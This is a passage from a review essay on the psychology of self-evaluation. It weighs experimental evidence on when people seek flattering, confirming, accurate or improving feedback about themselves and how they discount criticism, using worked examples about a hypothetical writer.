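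Unassertive people who thought assertiveness was fixed found criticism more accurate than praise, and those who thought it was changeable found praise more accurate. Dauenheimer and colleagues conclude that self-verification drives beliefs about feedback on fixed traits, and self-enhancement drives beliefs about feedback on changeable ones. But both effects are present in both groups, though a different one is larger in each. By the same calculation as for the invented writers, E (the enhancement effect) is 1.3 and V (the verification effect) is 2.5 among people who thought assertiveness was fixed. Among those who thought it was changeable, E is about 2.3 and V about 1.4.

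It isn't clear why believing they can change should make unassertive people doubt criticism. The researchers suggest that such people treat a failure as temporary, but someone who expects to be assertive next year can still admit to being unassertive today. Perhaps they thought they had already changed and their old opinion of themselves was out of date. If so, assertive people who thought the trait changeable should also have been more willing to believe a bad result, but they barely were.

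Another explanation is possible because the researchers measured beliefs about modifiability rather than varying them. The unassertive group included everyone from 0 to 5 on the scale. If people in this group who thought the trait was fixed also rated themselves lower, or were more certain of their ratings, the bad result would have matched their self-views better. Dunning's method of varying the belief would avoid this problem, but changing people's beliefs about a familiar trait is harder than changing their beliefs about one they have never heard of.

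### Wanting the truth or wanting to improve

The volunteers' choice of a second test also depended on whether they thought assertiveness could be changed. Those who thought so rated the form with feedback higher than the form without it (5.82 versus 4.48 out of 7). The others rated the two forms almost equally (4.86 and 4.71).

Dauenheimer and colleagues attribute the preference to self-assessment, but that motive alone can't explain why the preference appeared in only one group. A person who wants the truth for its own sake should want it about fixed traits too. She might want it more, because a measurement of a fixed trait will still be correct in ten years.

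People who thought they could not change seem to have been less interested in feedback mainly because they thought it less useful, rather than because they wanted the truth but feared it. The mood scores suggest that they did have more to fear. But if fear had been the main obstacle, a good first result should have made them more willing to have feedback on the second test, and it made little difference. They preferred the form with feedback by about 0.05 of a point after a bad result and about 0.25 after a good one. Assertive people who thought the trait changeable preferred that form by about 1.5 points after either result. Fear could still have played a part, since someone with a good result might refuse a second test for fear of spoiling it.

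Information about a changeable trait would be especially useful to people who want to improve. The second test offered a score but no advice, but a score can still show people whether they need to change and, later, whether they have succeeded. So these volunteers may have wanted an accurate assessment to help them improve. An experimenter could separate the wish for accuracy from the wish to improve by offering people a choice between an exact score and a set of exercises with no score.

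Some evidence suggests that a sense of control can make people less defensive even when they can't improve. *Mindset effects on information search in self-evaluation* (Bayer and Gollwitzer, 2005) describes two experiments by Trope, Gervey and Bolger (2002) in which people with low ability became less defensive if they believed they could either change the ability or control how it showed itself. For example, a writer who can't improve her dialogue may still be willing to hear how bad it is if she can write essays instead.

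Importance seems to strengthen whichever motive the other conditions favour. Dunning's participants wanted flattery about an ability that was important and that they thought was fixed. Bayer and Gollwitzer, however, cite work by Trope and Pomerantz (1998) in which people were more inclined to assess themselves in areas where competence mattered to them. Both findings make sense if importance makes the truth more valuable and also more painful. Koshi's students also fit this account, since they most preferred diagnostic tasks for abilities they both wanted and thought they could acquire.

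### How sure people are of themselves

As in the example of the magazines, people learn little from a test of an ability they are already sure about. If the writer is almost certain that she is bad at dialogue, she also has more to lose from feedback that contradicts this self-view, because she has come to rely on it. Self-verification theory therefore predicts that people will defend firm self-views and explore uncertain ones.

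Swann and Ely (1984) tested the first half of this prediction in interviews. They gave interviewers a false impression of the person they were about to meet, for instance that a woman who considered herself introverted was outgoing. The interviewers then tended to ask questions that prompted answers fitting that impression. Interviewees who were sure of their self-views still behaved consistently with them. Those who were unsure tended to behave as the interviewer expected, provided the interviewer was confident.

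Bayer and Gollwitzer cite this experiment as evidence that people are more concerned with verification when they are certain of themselves. It is good evidence that certainty makes people resist a mistaken impression, but they can do that without wanting confirmation. A woman who knows that she dislikes parties will give an introvert's answers to almost any honest question about them, while one who doesn't know may take the question as a hint about what she is like.

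Later studies of what people choose to hear about themselves measure the motive more directly. Swann, Pelham and Krull, for example, found that people try hardest to verify the self-views they are certain of. But when a study measures certainty without varying it, something else may explain the result. In Sedikides's 1993 experiments, for instance, people were more certain of their central traits but also considered them more important.

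The evidence for the other half of the prediction is better, because Trope and Ben-Yair varied certainty directly. Both abilities were new to their cadets, so importance can't easily explain why the cadets chose more problems on the ability they were less sure of. Numazaki's results suggest that the prediction may not extend to doubts about one's overall self-esteem.

### Before and after a decision

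A writer deciding whether to attempt a play needs to know how good her dialogue is. Once she has promised the script, doubts about her talent may only slow her down. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and his colleagues distinguish a deliberative mindset, in which people weigh whether to pursue a goal, from an implemental mindset, in which they plan how to achieve a goal they have chosen. Deliberating should make people open-minded and accurate, while planning should make them optimistic.

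Gollwitzer (2003), in *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control*, recalls that this theory began when he and Heinz Heckhausen found that people in the middle of a decision remembered more words than people making plans. They had expected the opposite, because deciding seemed to require more mental effort. They explained the result afterwards by supposing that undecided people are more receptive to information of all kinds, and Gollwitzer then set out to test predictions from this idea.

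The best-known test is a pair of experiments by Gollwitzer and Kinney (1989), who asked people to judge how much control they had over a light. On each trial, participants pressed a button or did not, then saw whether the light came on. Their actual control is the difference between how often the light comes on after a press and how often it comes on without one. The experimenters set this difference to zero, so the light came on equally often whether or not people pressed, in 75% of trials in one condition and 25% in the other. When a light comes on often, people commonly mistake this for a sign that they control it.

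In the first experiment, some participants had to find out which of two such devices they were more successful with. Others planned when to use each device, and then tried to turn on the light as often as possible. Both groups judged their control accurately when the light rarely came on. When it came on often, only the planners overestimated their control.

Gollwitzer and Kinney worried that the instructions had produced this result, since accuracy helps people compare two devices and optimism helps them persist. They therefore gave everyone in the second experiment the same task with the 75% light. Beforehand, one group wrote about the pros and cons of an unresolved decision in their own lives, such as whether to move out of the family home. Another group planned when, where and how to complete a personal project. Those who had deliberated gave the lowest estimates of their control, and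 the planners gave the highest.

A third group went straight to the light, without deliberating or planning first. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) report that this group overestimated their control significantly more than the deliberators did, but only tended to overestimate it less than the planners did. So the clearer result is that deliberating makes people more realistic than usual. Planning may also make them more optimistic than usual. The best evidence for this is a 1991 study by Wulf, which Gollwitzer describes, in which people receiving treatment for severe depression judged their control realistically when they had done no planning, but greatly overestimated it after planning a project.

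The 1989 experiments don't establish that people prefer accurate feedback before a decision and positive feedback after it, although Gregg and colleagues cite the paper for that claim. Participants didn't choose any feedback, and they made judgements about a light, not their own qualities. Taylor and Gollwitzer studied self-evaluation more directly in *Effects of mindset on positive illusions*. People who had deliberated rated themselves less favourably, and thought themselves at greater risk of misfortune, than people who had planned. Most scores for people who had done neither fell in between. This shows that the mindset changes how people see themselves, but we still have to infer what feedback they want.

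Bayer and Gollwitzer had 52 German students rate their own intellect, then spend about 20 minutes either deliberating over a personal problem or planning a project. A second experimenter, who claimed to be developing a new test, then asked how interested they were in the answers to eight questions about their abilities. Four questions were about strengths and four about weaknesses. Half of each were diagnostic, meaning that the answers would reveal a lot about intellect. For example, "Do I quickly find creative solutions?" is a diagnostic question about a strength, while a question about trouble with punctuation is a nondiagnostic question about a weakness.

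The main analysis compared the 18 students who thought most highly of their intellect with the 18 who thought least highly of it. Among the students with the highest opinions, deliberators wanted diagnostic answers about their weaknesses as much as about their strengths, while planners preferred to hear about their strengths (5.05 versus 4.36 out of 7). The theory predicts this result, but it comes from two groups of nine, and praise of their intellect would have confirmed these students' self-views as well as flattered them.

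Bayer and Gollwitzer say that students with low self-views showed the reverse pattern. Deliberators in this group preferred to hear about their strengths, perhaps because they feared an accurate answer, while planners showed no reliable preference. But the difference between the two mindsets was not significant in this group, so we can safely conclude only that deliberation did not have the same effect on everyone. These students also rated themselves barely below average, so the experiment could not show what a person with a firmly negative self-view would want.

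Other work suggests that deliberation can backfire when people have already made the decision. Bayer and Gollwitzer report a study by Gagné and Lydon (2001) of people highly committed to a romantic relationship. Those who weighed up whether to stay in it rated their partners more favourably than those who deliberated about something else. The researchers think that reopening the question was threatening, so people defended their choice. By the same logic, if someone asks the writer whether she should have promised that play, she may vigorously defend her dialogue.

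Both mindsets can apparently carry over to tasks unrelated to the one that produced them, as in the second experiment with the light. *Mindsets affect risk perception* (Keller and Gollwitzer, 2017) summarizes evidence for this. The writer might therefore judge her story more soberly on a day when she has been debating whether to move house.

### Mood and recent success

Criticism is unpleasant even when it is useful, and people may avoid it because they doubt they can cope with the discomfort. In *Reconciling Competing Motives in Self-Evaluation*, Trope and Neter (1994) proposed that good experiences make people feel able to cope. In their first experiment, people who had just succeeded at something were more interested in negative feedback about something unrelated. In their second, a good mood had the same effect.

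A third experiment tested whether people deliberately prepare themselves for criticism. While participants waited for new feedback, they could read about a past success. If they had to receive the feedback, they read for longer the worse they expected it to be. If they could decline it, their reading time rose with the expected severity up to a point and then fell, probably because people expecting very bad news planned to refuse it and so had nothing to prepare for.

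This pattern supports Trope and Neter's explanation over a simpler one, that cheerful people want feedback because they expect it to be good. People who expected good news would have no reason to build themselves up before bad news. Sedikides and Hepper report in *Self-Improvement* that self-affirmation, in which people typically reflect on values that matter to them, also makes people want more feedback that is threatening now but likely to be useful later. As with modifiability, the usefulness of the feedback makes it hard to tell whether people in a good mood want to know themselves better or to improve themselves.

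Low mood does not simply have the opposite effect. Gregg and colleagues list melancholy among the things that curb self-enhancement, but sad people aren't necessarily more interested in the truth. They may just think worse of themselves, and a gloomy self-view can be as inaccurate as a flattering one.

Mood also can't explain the effects of decisions. Taylor and Gollwitzer found that deliberating put people in a worse mood than planning did. If mood were responsible, the planners should have been more willing to hear about their weaknesses. Bayer and Gollwitzer make this point about their confident students, among whom those deliberating were more even-handed than those planning. Needing an answer for a decision can apparently make people want it even when they aren't in the best mood to hear it.

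### Pursuing gains and avoiding losses

People may also raise or lower their opinion of themselves because doing so helps them work. Scholer, Ozaki and Higgins (2014), in *Inflating and deflating the self*, distinguish a promotion focus, in which people concentrate on advancing and are sensitive to possible gains, from a prevention focus, in which they concentrate on safety and are sensitive to possible losses. Eagerness suits the first and vigilance the second. A writer hoping to win a prize may work better if she thinks about her talent, while one checking proofs may work better if she thinks about her mistakes.

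Scholer and colleagues put students in either a promotion focus or a prevention focus. They found that positive self-knowledge came to mind more readily, relative to negative self-knowledge, in the promotion group. People with a promotion focus also reported higher self-esteem during a task. They persisted longer at anagrams if they had been thinking about their strengths instead of their weaknesses, but people with a prevention focus did not.

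These experiments measured how people saw themselves, so they bear only indirectly on feedback. But they raise a difficulty for studies of self-verification, because someone who seeks criticism to stay alert will look as if she wants her negative self-view confirmed. Scholer and colleagues describe research by Norem and Cantor on defensive pessimists, who expect the worst but generally do as well as optimists. These pessimists performed worse when researchers pointed out that their expectations did not match their past results. Such people might reasonably avoid praise before an important task and enjoy it afterwards.

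### The conditions compared

The ratings of evidence below concern the motive behind people's choice of feedback, except where the table mentions another measure.

| Condition | Motive it favours | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute seems changeable | Self-assessment or self-improvement | Moderate: Dunning varied the belief, and a second experiment agrees, but neither separates the two motives |
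| The attribute seems fixed and is important | Self-enhancement | Limited: it rests mainly on Dunning's experiments with an unfamiliar ability |
| The attribute seems fixed, and people judge the accuracy of feedback | Self-verification | Limited: one experiment, which measured the belief and did not vary it |
| The self-view is firm | Self-verification | Moderate: several studies agree, but firm self-views may also be better informed |
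| People are unsure of a particular ability | Self-assessment | Fairly strong: Trope and Ben-Yair varied certainty, though doubt about overall self-esteem may work differently |
| A decision still lies ahead | Self-assessment | Good for realistic judgement, weak for choice of feedback |
| People are planning how to carry out a decision | Self-enhancement | Moderate for optimistic judgement, weak for choice of feedback |
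| People are in a good mood or have just succeeded | Self-assessment or self-improvement | Moderate: three experiments support the same explanation |
| People are concentrating on possible gains | Self-enhancement | Weak: the experiments measured self-views and persistence |

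## Is the wish to improve a fourth motive, and how do the motives fit together?

A writer who asks how bad her dialogue is may be curious, or she may be planning to rewrite it. Psychologists disagree about whether these are two motives or one. In *Dynamics of Identity*, Gregg and colleagues name three fundamental motives, for accurate, positive and consistent views of oneself, and leave out improvement. *Quantifying self-motives*, which Gregg and Sedikides co-wrote and published the same year, lists four.

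Taylor, Neter and Wayment (1995), in *Self-evaluation processes*, treated self-improvement as a separate motive. According to Sedikides and Hepper, the young adults in this research thought that past threats and failures were likely to arouse it. They also said that two kinds of information were useful for improving: feedback about the person they might become, and comparisons with people who were doing better.

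This is some evidence for a separate motive, because neither kind of information is ideal for the other motives. If the writer compares herself only with better writers, she learns little about her own level and is unlikely to feel flattered, but she can learn what good dialogue looks like.

A companion study suggests that the division is less neat. Wayment and Taylor (1995), in *Self-Evaluation Processes*, asked people how useful eight types of information were for accuracy, enhancement and improvement in their academic and social lives. Participants considered information about their personal standards the most useful for all three.

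The contrary view is that the wish to improve is only self-assessment put to use. The writer can't correct her dialogue until she knows what is wrong with it, so a wish to improve will usually look like a wish for the truth. Sedikides and John Skowronski suggested in 2000 that the two evolved as a pair of learning motives, one for finding out what we are like and one for finding out how to become better.

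The two wishes can still require different feedback. A bare ranking would only show the writer how good she is, whereas she could learn what to change from a few rewritten lines without finding out how good she is.

### How much people say they want each kind of feedback

Gregg and colleagues measured the four motives with eight statements, two for each, which people rated from 1 to 7. The improvement statements were about liking to hear "that I can be a better person" and wanting to discover "that I can improve myself". The table shows the average ratings in two of the study's five samples.

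| Motive | 251 psychology students | 102 mathematics students |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | 5.66 | 5.90 |
| Self-assessment | 5.55 | 5.67 |
| Self-verification | 5.22 | 5.16 |
| Self-improvement | 5.04 | 5.22 |

Students said they wanted all four, and they wanted praise most in both samples. In pooled data from 426 students, the wants for assessment and improvement were the most closely linked, with a correlation of 0.58. This figure already allows for measurement error, so it would be close to 1 if the two were the same want, but they share about a third of their variation.

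The researchers also found that a model with four separate motives fitted the data better than one with two. This is weaker evidence for a separate improvement motive than it seems, because the two-motive model merged enhancement with verification as well as assessment with improvement, and either merger could have caused the worse fit.

The students who built bridges out of newspaper provide a better test, because they had rated the eight statements one to four days earlier. Those who had said they wanted to improve were more interested in the summary about their potential, as expected, but also in the honest assessment of their problem-solving. The standardized coefficients were 0.43 and 0.28, meaning that students whose wish to improve was one standard deviation stronger were 0.43 standard deviations more interested in the first summary and 0.28 in the second, with the other wants held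 constant. Those who had said they wanted the truth were not reliably more interested in either summary (0.14 for potential and 0.19 for the honest assessment).

The sample was only 96 students, so the differences between these coefficients are uncertain. But the pattern suggests that people often want an assessment because they want to improve. That is hard to explain if improvement is only a by-product of wanting the truth.

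The wording of the statements is a problem, though, because hearing that one can become a better person is good news, and a summary of one's potential also sounds pleasant. The students probably weren't just looking for flattery, since their wishes for improvement and enhancement were almost unrelated (0.01), but they weren't asked whether they would like a list of their mistakes.

The wish to improve was also the least stable from day to day. When 57 students rated the statements again two days later, the correlation between the two occasions, corrected for measurement error, was 0.60 for this wish and over 0.9 for each of the others. This is consistent with the view of Taylor and colleagues' participants that particular events arouse the wish to improve.

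### When people prefer, remember and profit from improving feedback

Sedikides and Hepper define improving feedback as anything that helps people progress or shows them that they are progressing. This definition combines two kinds of feedback that people may want for different reasons. Someone who wants advice probably wants to improve, but someone who wants to hear how far she has come may just want praise.

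Some of the evidence in their review has this ambiguity. For example, people criticize their distant past selves more than their recent ones, and think they have improved but their acquaintances have not. Sedikides and Hepper suggest that the wish to improve may be partly responsible. Self-enhancement seems a better explanation, because the writer can make her current stories look better just by criticizing her early ones.

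Preferences for a rising income are also ambiguous. In a study by Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), 83% of people preferred wages that rose over five years to wages that fell, although the total was the same. Only 56% preferred a rising income when it came from rent. The difference suggests that people want their own performance to improve, since wages are a reward for work. But people who wanted to feel successful would make the same choice.

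Experiments in which people ask about their weaknesses are more convincing. Kumashiro and Sedikides (2005) gave people an intelligence test, had them write about one of their relationships, and then gave them all poor results. Those who had written about a close and happy relationship were more interested in hearing about their intellectual weaknesses than those who had written about a distant or unhappy one. As in Trope and Neter's experiments on mood, a pleasant experience seems to have made criticism easier to face.

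The wish to improve can also make criticism easier to remember. People usually remember criticism of their important traits worse than praise of them. The psychologist Jeffrey Green and his colleagues found that this gap disappeared when people had just succeeded at a creativity test, or when they believed that the traits could change. In the most direct experiment, people first made sentences out of jumbled words. Those given words like "improved" and "aspirations" later remembered criticism of themselves as well as they remembered praise. They had not received any good news beforehand, so the thought of improving probably helped them remember the criticism.

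Whether people benefit from criticism depends on the task and on their state of mind. Vancouver and Tischner (2004) told people that they had done well or badly at a task and then had them repeat it. On a demanding task, people did worse after negative feedback than after positive feedback. But if they had affirmed themselves first, or if the task was simple, they did slightly better after negative feedback. Having a goal also helps. Bandura and Cervone (1983) found that people performed best on a physical task when they had a goal of improving by 40% and were told that they had improved by 24% so far. The goal or the feedback alone was less effective.

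In two studies by Strube and Yost (1993), people who generally tend to seek accurate information about themselves did better on a second exam or task after doing badly on the first. This is further evidence that assessment helps people improve, though such people may also be more conscientious.

People also enjoy progress for its own sake, or at least don't mind a poor start. Hepper, Luke and Sedikides (2008) gave people invented results on four successive tests. One group was told each time that they had done better than about 90% of others. The other group was told that they had done better than 59% on the first test, rising to 92% on the last. Satisfaction fell over the four tests in the first group and rose in the second. In later experiments with a simulated stock market, people found steadily improving results as satisfying overall as results that were excellent throughout. If people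 cared only about how favourable each result was, they should have preferred the consistently excellent results.

### Self-enhancement as the ultimate aim

In 1995 and 1997, Sedikides and Michael Strube proposed the Self-Concept Enhancing Tactician model, which arranges the four motives in a hierarchy. Self-enhancement is at the top, and people can pursue it candidly or tactically. The tactical route includes seeking consistency or improvement, and Sedikides and Gregg later used it to explain truth seeking too. Circumstances determine which route people take.

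An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between the two routes. Suppose a kind friend's praise would raise the writer's opinion of herself by 1 point. A strict editor's criticism would lower it by 2 points, but would also have a 50% chance of helping her write a successful play, which would raise her opinion of herself by 10. The editor's expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 points, compared with 1 from the friend, so she should choose the editor.

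If she thinks she can't improve her dialogue, the editor's feedback would only lose her 2 points, so she should choose the friend. This agrees with Dunning's finding that people want flattery about important abilities they believe are fixed. If she thinks the chance of success is 25%, the editor's feedback is worth 0.5 points and she should still choose the friend. But if a good mood halves the pain of criticism, his feedback is worth 1.5 points at the same odds, and she should choose him. The model can therefore account for several conditions that make people switch from one motive to another.

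### What could count against the model?

The calculation gives definite answers only because the numbers are fixed in advance. Without fixed numbers, the model fits almost any choice, as does Sedikides and Gregg's argument about tactics. Sedikides, Gaertner and Cai (2015), in *On the Panculturality of Self-enhancement and Self-protection Motivation*, make the model even more flexible. They write that culture can affect how much people eat but not how hungry they get, and that people may likewise criticize themselves even though their underlying motive is to self-enhance.

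We can tell that a dieter is hungry without watching her eat, for instance by counting the hours since her last meal. To support the model, we would similarly need evidence other than self-criticism that someone who criticizes herself wants to self-enhance.

Such evidence might come from whether the motives vary together. If people seek truth and improvement in order to think well of themselves, we might expect those who most want to think well of themselves to seek truth and improvement most. But Gregg and colleagues found that the desire for enhancement was almost uncorrelated with the desire for assessment (0.02) and the desire for improvement (0.01). They argue that the links are too loose to appear as stable differences between people, because there are many other ways to self-enhance and many other reasons to improve.

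This reply is reasonable, and there is another defence of the model. The enhancement statements were about wanting to hear flattering things, which is the candid route. People who favour the tactical route might score low on these statements and high on the others, which would hide any common motive. But if the model is compatible with a positive, zero or negative correlation, the correlation can't be evidence for it either.

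A better experiment would remove the later benefit. Suppose people expect to do badly on a test of an ability that they can't change, will never use again and don't have to discuss with anyone. They can choose to see either an accurate result or a list of their strengths. On the tactical account, they have no reason to choose the accurate result, because it would hurt them now and could not help them later. If many chose it anyway, that would be evidence against the model.

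Existing experiments come close to this test but don't settle the question. Dauenheimer and colleagues' volunteers who thought assertiveness was fixed were almost indifferent to further feedback, which is consistent with the model. But Trope's students preferred versions of a hand-eye game on which low scores would reveal low skill. It is hard to see how finding out that they had low skill could have made them prouder later, though they may not have expected low scores.

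Enhancement could be a means to improvement instead of the other way round. In Kurman (2006), people did badly on a geometry test that included unsolvable problems and returned a week later for a solvable version. Those who had overestimated how well they would do on the first test practised for longer, and longer practice predicted better results. An inflated self-view may be useful partly because it keeps people working. This makes it less obvious which motive should be at the top of the hierarchy.

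### Prediction instead of praise

Swann rejects the hierarchy. He argues that confirmation gives people predictability, which is useful whether or not their self-views are flattering. In *Self and Identity*, Swann and Bosson trace the emphasis on winning approval to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 compared people to actors taking on whatever role a scene requires. Many social psychologists of the 1960s adopted this picture. Such an actor has no lasting self-view to defend, so researchers had little reason to look for a wish to confirm one. Even research on consistency mostly examined how people save face after doing something embarrassing.

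The two accounts differ most clearly about people with negative self-views. If verification mainly serves enhancement, these people should want it less than others do, because it confirms something unpleasant. If it serves prediction, they should want it about as much as others do.

People's stated wishes support the first account. In three of Gregg and colleagues' samples, people with higher self-esteem expressed a stronger wish for confirmation, with correlations of 0.47, 0.51 and 0.22. But people's choices can support the second account. Gregg and colleagues cite an experiment by Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996) in which people chose between a favourable and an unfavourable summary of their personality. Among those with high self-esteem, 75% chose the favourable summary, while 64% of those with low self-esteem and 82% of those with depression chose the unfavourable one.

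Stated wants and choices might disagree for several reasons. People can rate all four wants highly, but to choose one summary they have to give up another. This may be why verification did better in Kwang and Swann's pooled studies when people had to choose. Half of the statements were also about what people like to hear, and the crossfire experiment suggests that liking depends more on valence than choosing does. The writer could truthfully say that she doesn't like to hear that her dialogue is bad, and still turn to the critic.

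General wants are also only a rough guide to particular ones. The four general wants together explained 7% of the variation in how much the bridge-builders wanted praise, and 28% of the variation in how much they wanted the summary about their potential. The students also only said what they wanted and never received any summaries, and people may sincerely misjudge what they would choose. Deliberately trying to look good is a less likely problem, because the wants were almost unrelated to a measure of how far people try to make a good impression.

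The candid version of self-enhancement has difficulty explaining the choices in Giesler's experiment, but those choices do not conclusively support Swann's self-verification theory. People may choose an unfavourable summary mainly because they find it more credible, as the experiments with student and expert evaluators suggest.

### Information for decisions

Trope's account gives accuracy a different purpose. People accept some discomfort now so that they can make better decisions later about what to attempt.

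Suppose the writer thinks there is a 50% chance that she is good at dialogue. She can write a play, which is worth 10 points to her if she is good and nothing if she is not, or essays, which are worth 4 points either way. If she has to decide now, she should write the play, which is worth 5 points on average. But she may be able to send a scene first to the magazine that accepts 80% of able writers and 20% of less able ones. If the magazine accepts it, the play is worth 8 points on average. If the magazine rejects it, the play is worth only 2, so she should write essays and get 4. The two answers are equally likely, so her average rises from 5 to 6, and the information is worth 1 point.

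If essays were worth only 1 point, she would write the play even after a rejection, so the magazine's answer would be worth nothing to her. So if people want accuracy only to make decisions, their interest in an answer should depend on whether it could change what they do. Answers that could do so may be uncommon if Brown and Dutton are right that people can manage without accurate self-knowledge.

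Tactical self-enhancement also involves accepting pain now for a benefit later, and Trope argued that accurate self-knowledge protects self-esteem in the long run. The accounts differ over what the benefit is. Suppose the editor's verdict might persuade the writer to hand the dialogue to a co-author, leaving her with a better play but less to be proud of. Trope's account predicts that she will want the verdict if she cares enough about the play, whereas the tactical account predicts that she will avoid it.

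The table shows what each account predicts in three other situations, if the motive it describes is the only one at work.

| The writer's situation | Enhancement as the ultimate aim | Verification for prediction and control | Accuracy for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is sure her dialogue is bad, and is giving up writing | Praise | Criticism | No preference |
| She is unsure, and must choose between a play and essays | An informative verdict, if later success would outweigh the pain | No strong preference | An informative verdict |
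| She is unsure, and has no decision to make | Praise | No strong preference | No preference |

The last row also allows for the possibility that she is simply curious, which all three accounts leave out. The students who gave up money to see an algorithm's score instead of their own rating had no obvious decision to make. Gregg and colleagues suggest that people may value self-knowledge for its own sake, which could explain why wanting assessment and wanting improvement only partly overlap.

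## How do people treat the source of an unfavourable evaluation?

Suppose the strict editor tells the writer that her dialogue is bad. She may accept this, but she can also make the criticism hurt less by deciding that he has no ear for dialogue, that one scene is too little to judge by, or that dialogue hardly matters in her stories. She can also ask for a second opinion, or forget most of what he wrote. Psychologists have found some evidence for each of these responses. It is harder to show that people respond this way because criticism hurts, since someone with good reason to think well of herself ought to doubt an unfavourable verdict anyway.

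### Blaming the test or the evaluator

Kunda's (1990) review of how wishes affect reasoning describes an experiment by Wyer and Frey (1983). Wyer and Frey told people that they had done well or badly on an intelligence test, then gave them a report with arguments for and against such tests. People who thought they had failed judged intelligence tests less valid than did people who thought they had succeeded. Those who thought they had failed also remembered more of the arguments for the tests, perhaps because they had tried to refute them.

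Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Holt found in 1985 that people's results on a test can affect how they judge research about that test. They told students they had succeeded or failed on a test of social sensitivity, then showed them one study that supported the test's validity and another that did not. Compared with students who had failed, those who had succeeded thought the supportive study was better conducted and the other study was worse conducted.

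Stake (1982), in *Reactions to Positive and Negative Feedback*, measured several of these responses in 236 students who took tests of their potential for college and careers. Students with good results rated the tests' accuracy at 5.06 out of 7, and those with bad results rated it at 3.90. Successful students credited ability much more than chance (4.26 versus 3.04), while unsuccessful students blamed chance slightly more than ability (3.61 versus 3.37). In a second experiment, Stake told 190 students that they were above or below average at a task with digits and symbols. Those told they were below average said afterwards that doing well had been less important to them (4.84 versus 5.29).

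People also doubt human evaluators, including some who evaluate them favourably. The studies of credibility and blame that Stake cites, including a 1975 experiment by Shrauger and Lund, partly support self-enhancement and partly support consistency with the self-view. Ratings of the evaluator's competence in the 1987 crossfire experiment were similarly mixed.

### Asking for more evidence

In *Motivated Skepticism*, Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) studied how much evidence people want before they accept an unwelcome conclusion. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert described their best-known procedure in an article quoted by the blog Decision Science News. Ditto and Lopez told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. They told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and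 others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the first group got good news and the second got bad news from the same result.

People who were getting bad news took longer to decide the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate and mentioned more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

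In another experiment, people turned over cards with information about a student's intelligence. According to Gilbert's account in Decision Science News, they kept looking for something nice to say if they liked the student, but gave up after a few cards if they did not.

### When is doubt reasonable?

Kunda points out that Wyer and Frey's participants may have been right to doubt the test. If people believe they are intelligent, a test that gives them a low score is more likely to be a bad test.

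The calculation for the careful or careless editor also works for a test of literary talent that is equally likely to be sound (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). How much a writer should trust the test afterwards depends on what she already believed about herself:

| Initial belief that she is talented | Belief that the test is sound, after passing | Belief that the test is sound, after failing |
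|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 57% | 40% |
| 90% | 62% | 26% |

A writer who has sold several stories and is 90% sure of her talent should trust a test of that talent much less if she fails it than if she passes. A beginner with no idea whether she is talented should trust the test equally either way. Since most people have positive self-views, the average person will doubt a failure more than a success, even if nobody minds failing.

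Assigning the results at random doesn't remove this problem. It ensures that the people who fail started with the same opinion of themselves, on average, as the people who pass, but only the bad result contradicts that opinion.

The experiment with the strip has the same weakness. Suppose a student thinks she has a 95% chance of being healthy, and that a strip that is going to turn green has a 50% chance of doing so within a minute. If green means healthy and nothing has happened after a minute, there is still a 90% chance that the strip will change (0.475 / 0.525), so she should keep waiting. If green means deficient, the chance is under 3%, and she can reasonably stop. In two earlier studies, people who were told they had an enzyme deficiency considered the test less accurate and the condition less serious than people who were not. Kunda makes a similar objection to these studies, because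 students tend to assume that they are healthier than average.

People may scrutinise unfavourable feedback more closely for reasons other than wounded pride. According to Edwards and Smith (1996), it is widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine information. McKenzie, Wixted and Noelle (2004), in *Explaining Purportedly Irrational Behavior by Modeling Skepticism in Task Parameters*, add that many apparent demonstrations of irrationality assume that participants believe whatever the experimenter tells them. Most of these feedback experiments used invented results, so participants who distrusted the results were right.

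Psychologists had a similar dispute about why people take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances, which Alicke and Sedikides (2009) recount in *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection*. Miller and Ross argued in 1975 that people expect to succeed more often than fail, and attribute expected results to themselves. Alicke and Sedikides think later evidence strongly favoured a motivational explanation, but the dispute went on long enough that Tetlock and Levi asked in 1982 whether anyone could separate the two explanations at all.

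### Experiments that control for prior belief

An experimenter can separate the effect of unfavourable news from the effect of surprise by making good and bad news equally surprising. Stake asked students to estimate their own potential as a percentile, then gave each of them a result 12 to 15 points above or below that estimate. Students whose results were above their estimates rated the tests 1.16 points more accurate than students whose results were below. Sicoly and Ross made a similar comparison in their experiment on credit and blame, where an observer's opinion was either kinder or harsher than what people had already said about themselves.

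Both experiments assume that people report their real opinion of themselves. If a student privately puts herself at the 80th percentile but modestly tells the experimenter 70, a result of 83 is closer to her real opinion than a result of 57. Modesty could also help explain why the gap in Stake's accuracy ratings was large for students with high and medium self-esteem (1.36 and 1.55 points) but small and unreliable for those with low self-esteem (0.59). Students with low self-esteem may have understated their opinion of themselves less, and may also have been less inclined to defend themselves.

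Kunda controlled for prior belief differently in 1987, by having men and women read an article that claimed caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, as they should have if heavy consumers had held different beliefs about caffeine from the start. The women also differed only when the article described the risk as serious. This is better evidence that people doubt what they don't want to be true, though the threat was to their health and not to their opinion of their abilities.

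In a later study, Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed account of research which found that caffeine either sped up or slowed the progress of a disease. People for whom the conclusion was bad news listed fewer strengths in the methods, but they could still tell the stronger parts from the weaker ones. Kunda concludes that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it to themselves. On this view, the writer needs a plausible complaint to dismiss an editor, such as that he mostly publishes poetry.

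Rational doubt probably explains much of the distrust of bad news in the simpler experiments, which did not control for what people already believed. It does not easily explain the caffeine results, and it explains Stake's results only if many of her students understated their opinions of themselves.

Stake also found that distrust of the tests did not protect the students' self-views. When they rated their own potential again after receiving their results, those with good results raised their estimates by about 8 points and those with bad results lowered theirs by about 7. Both groups moved roughly halfway towards the result. If the second group had really thought the tests less accurate, they should have moved less. Perhaps they largely believed the tests they complained about. They may also have lowered their estimates partly to avoid seeming vain to the experimenter, who knew their scores.

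### Forgetting the criticism

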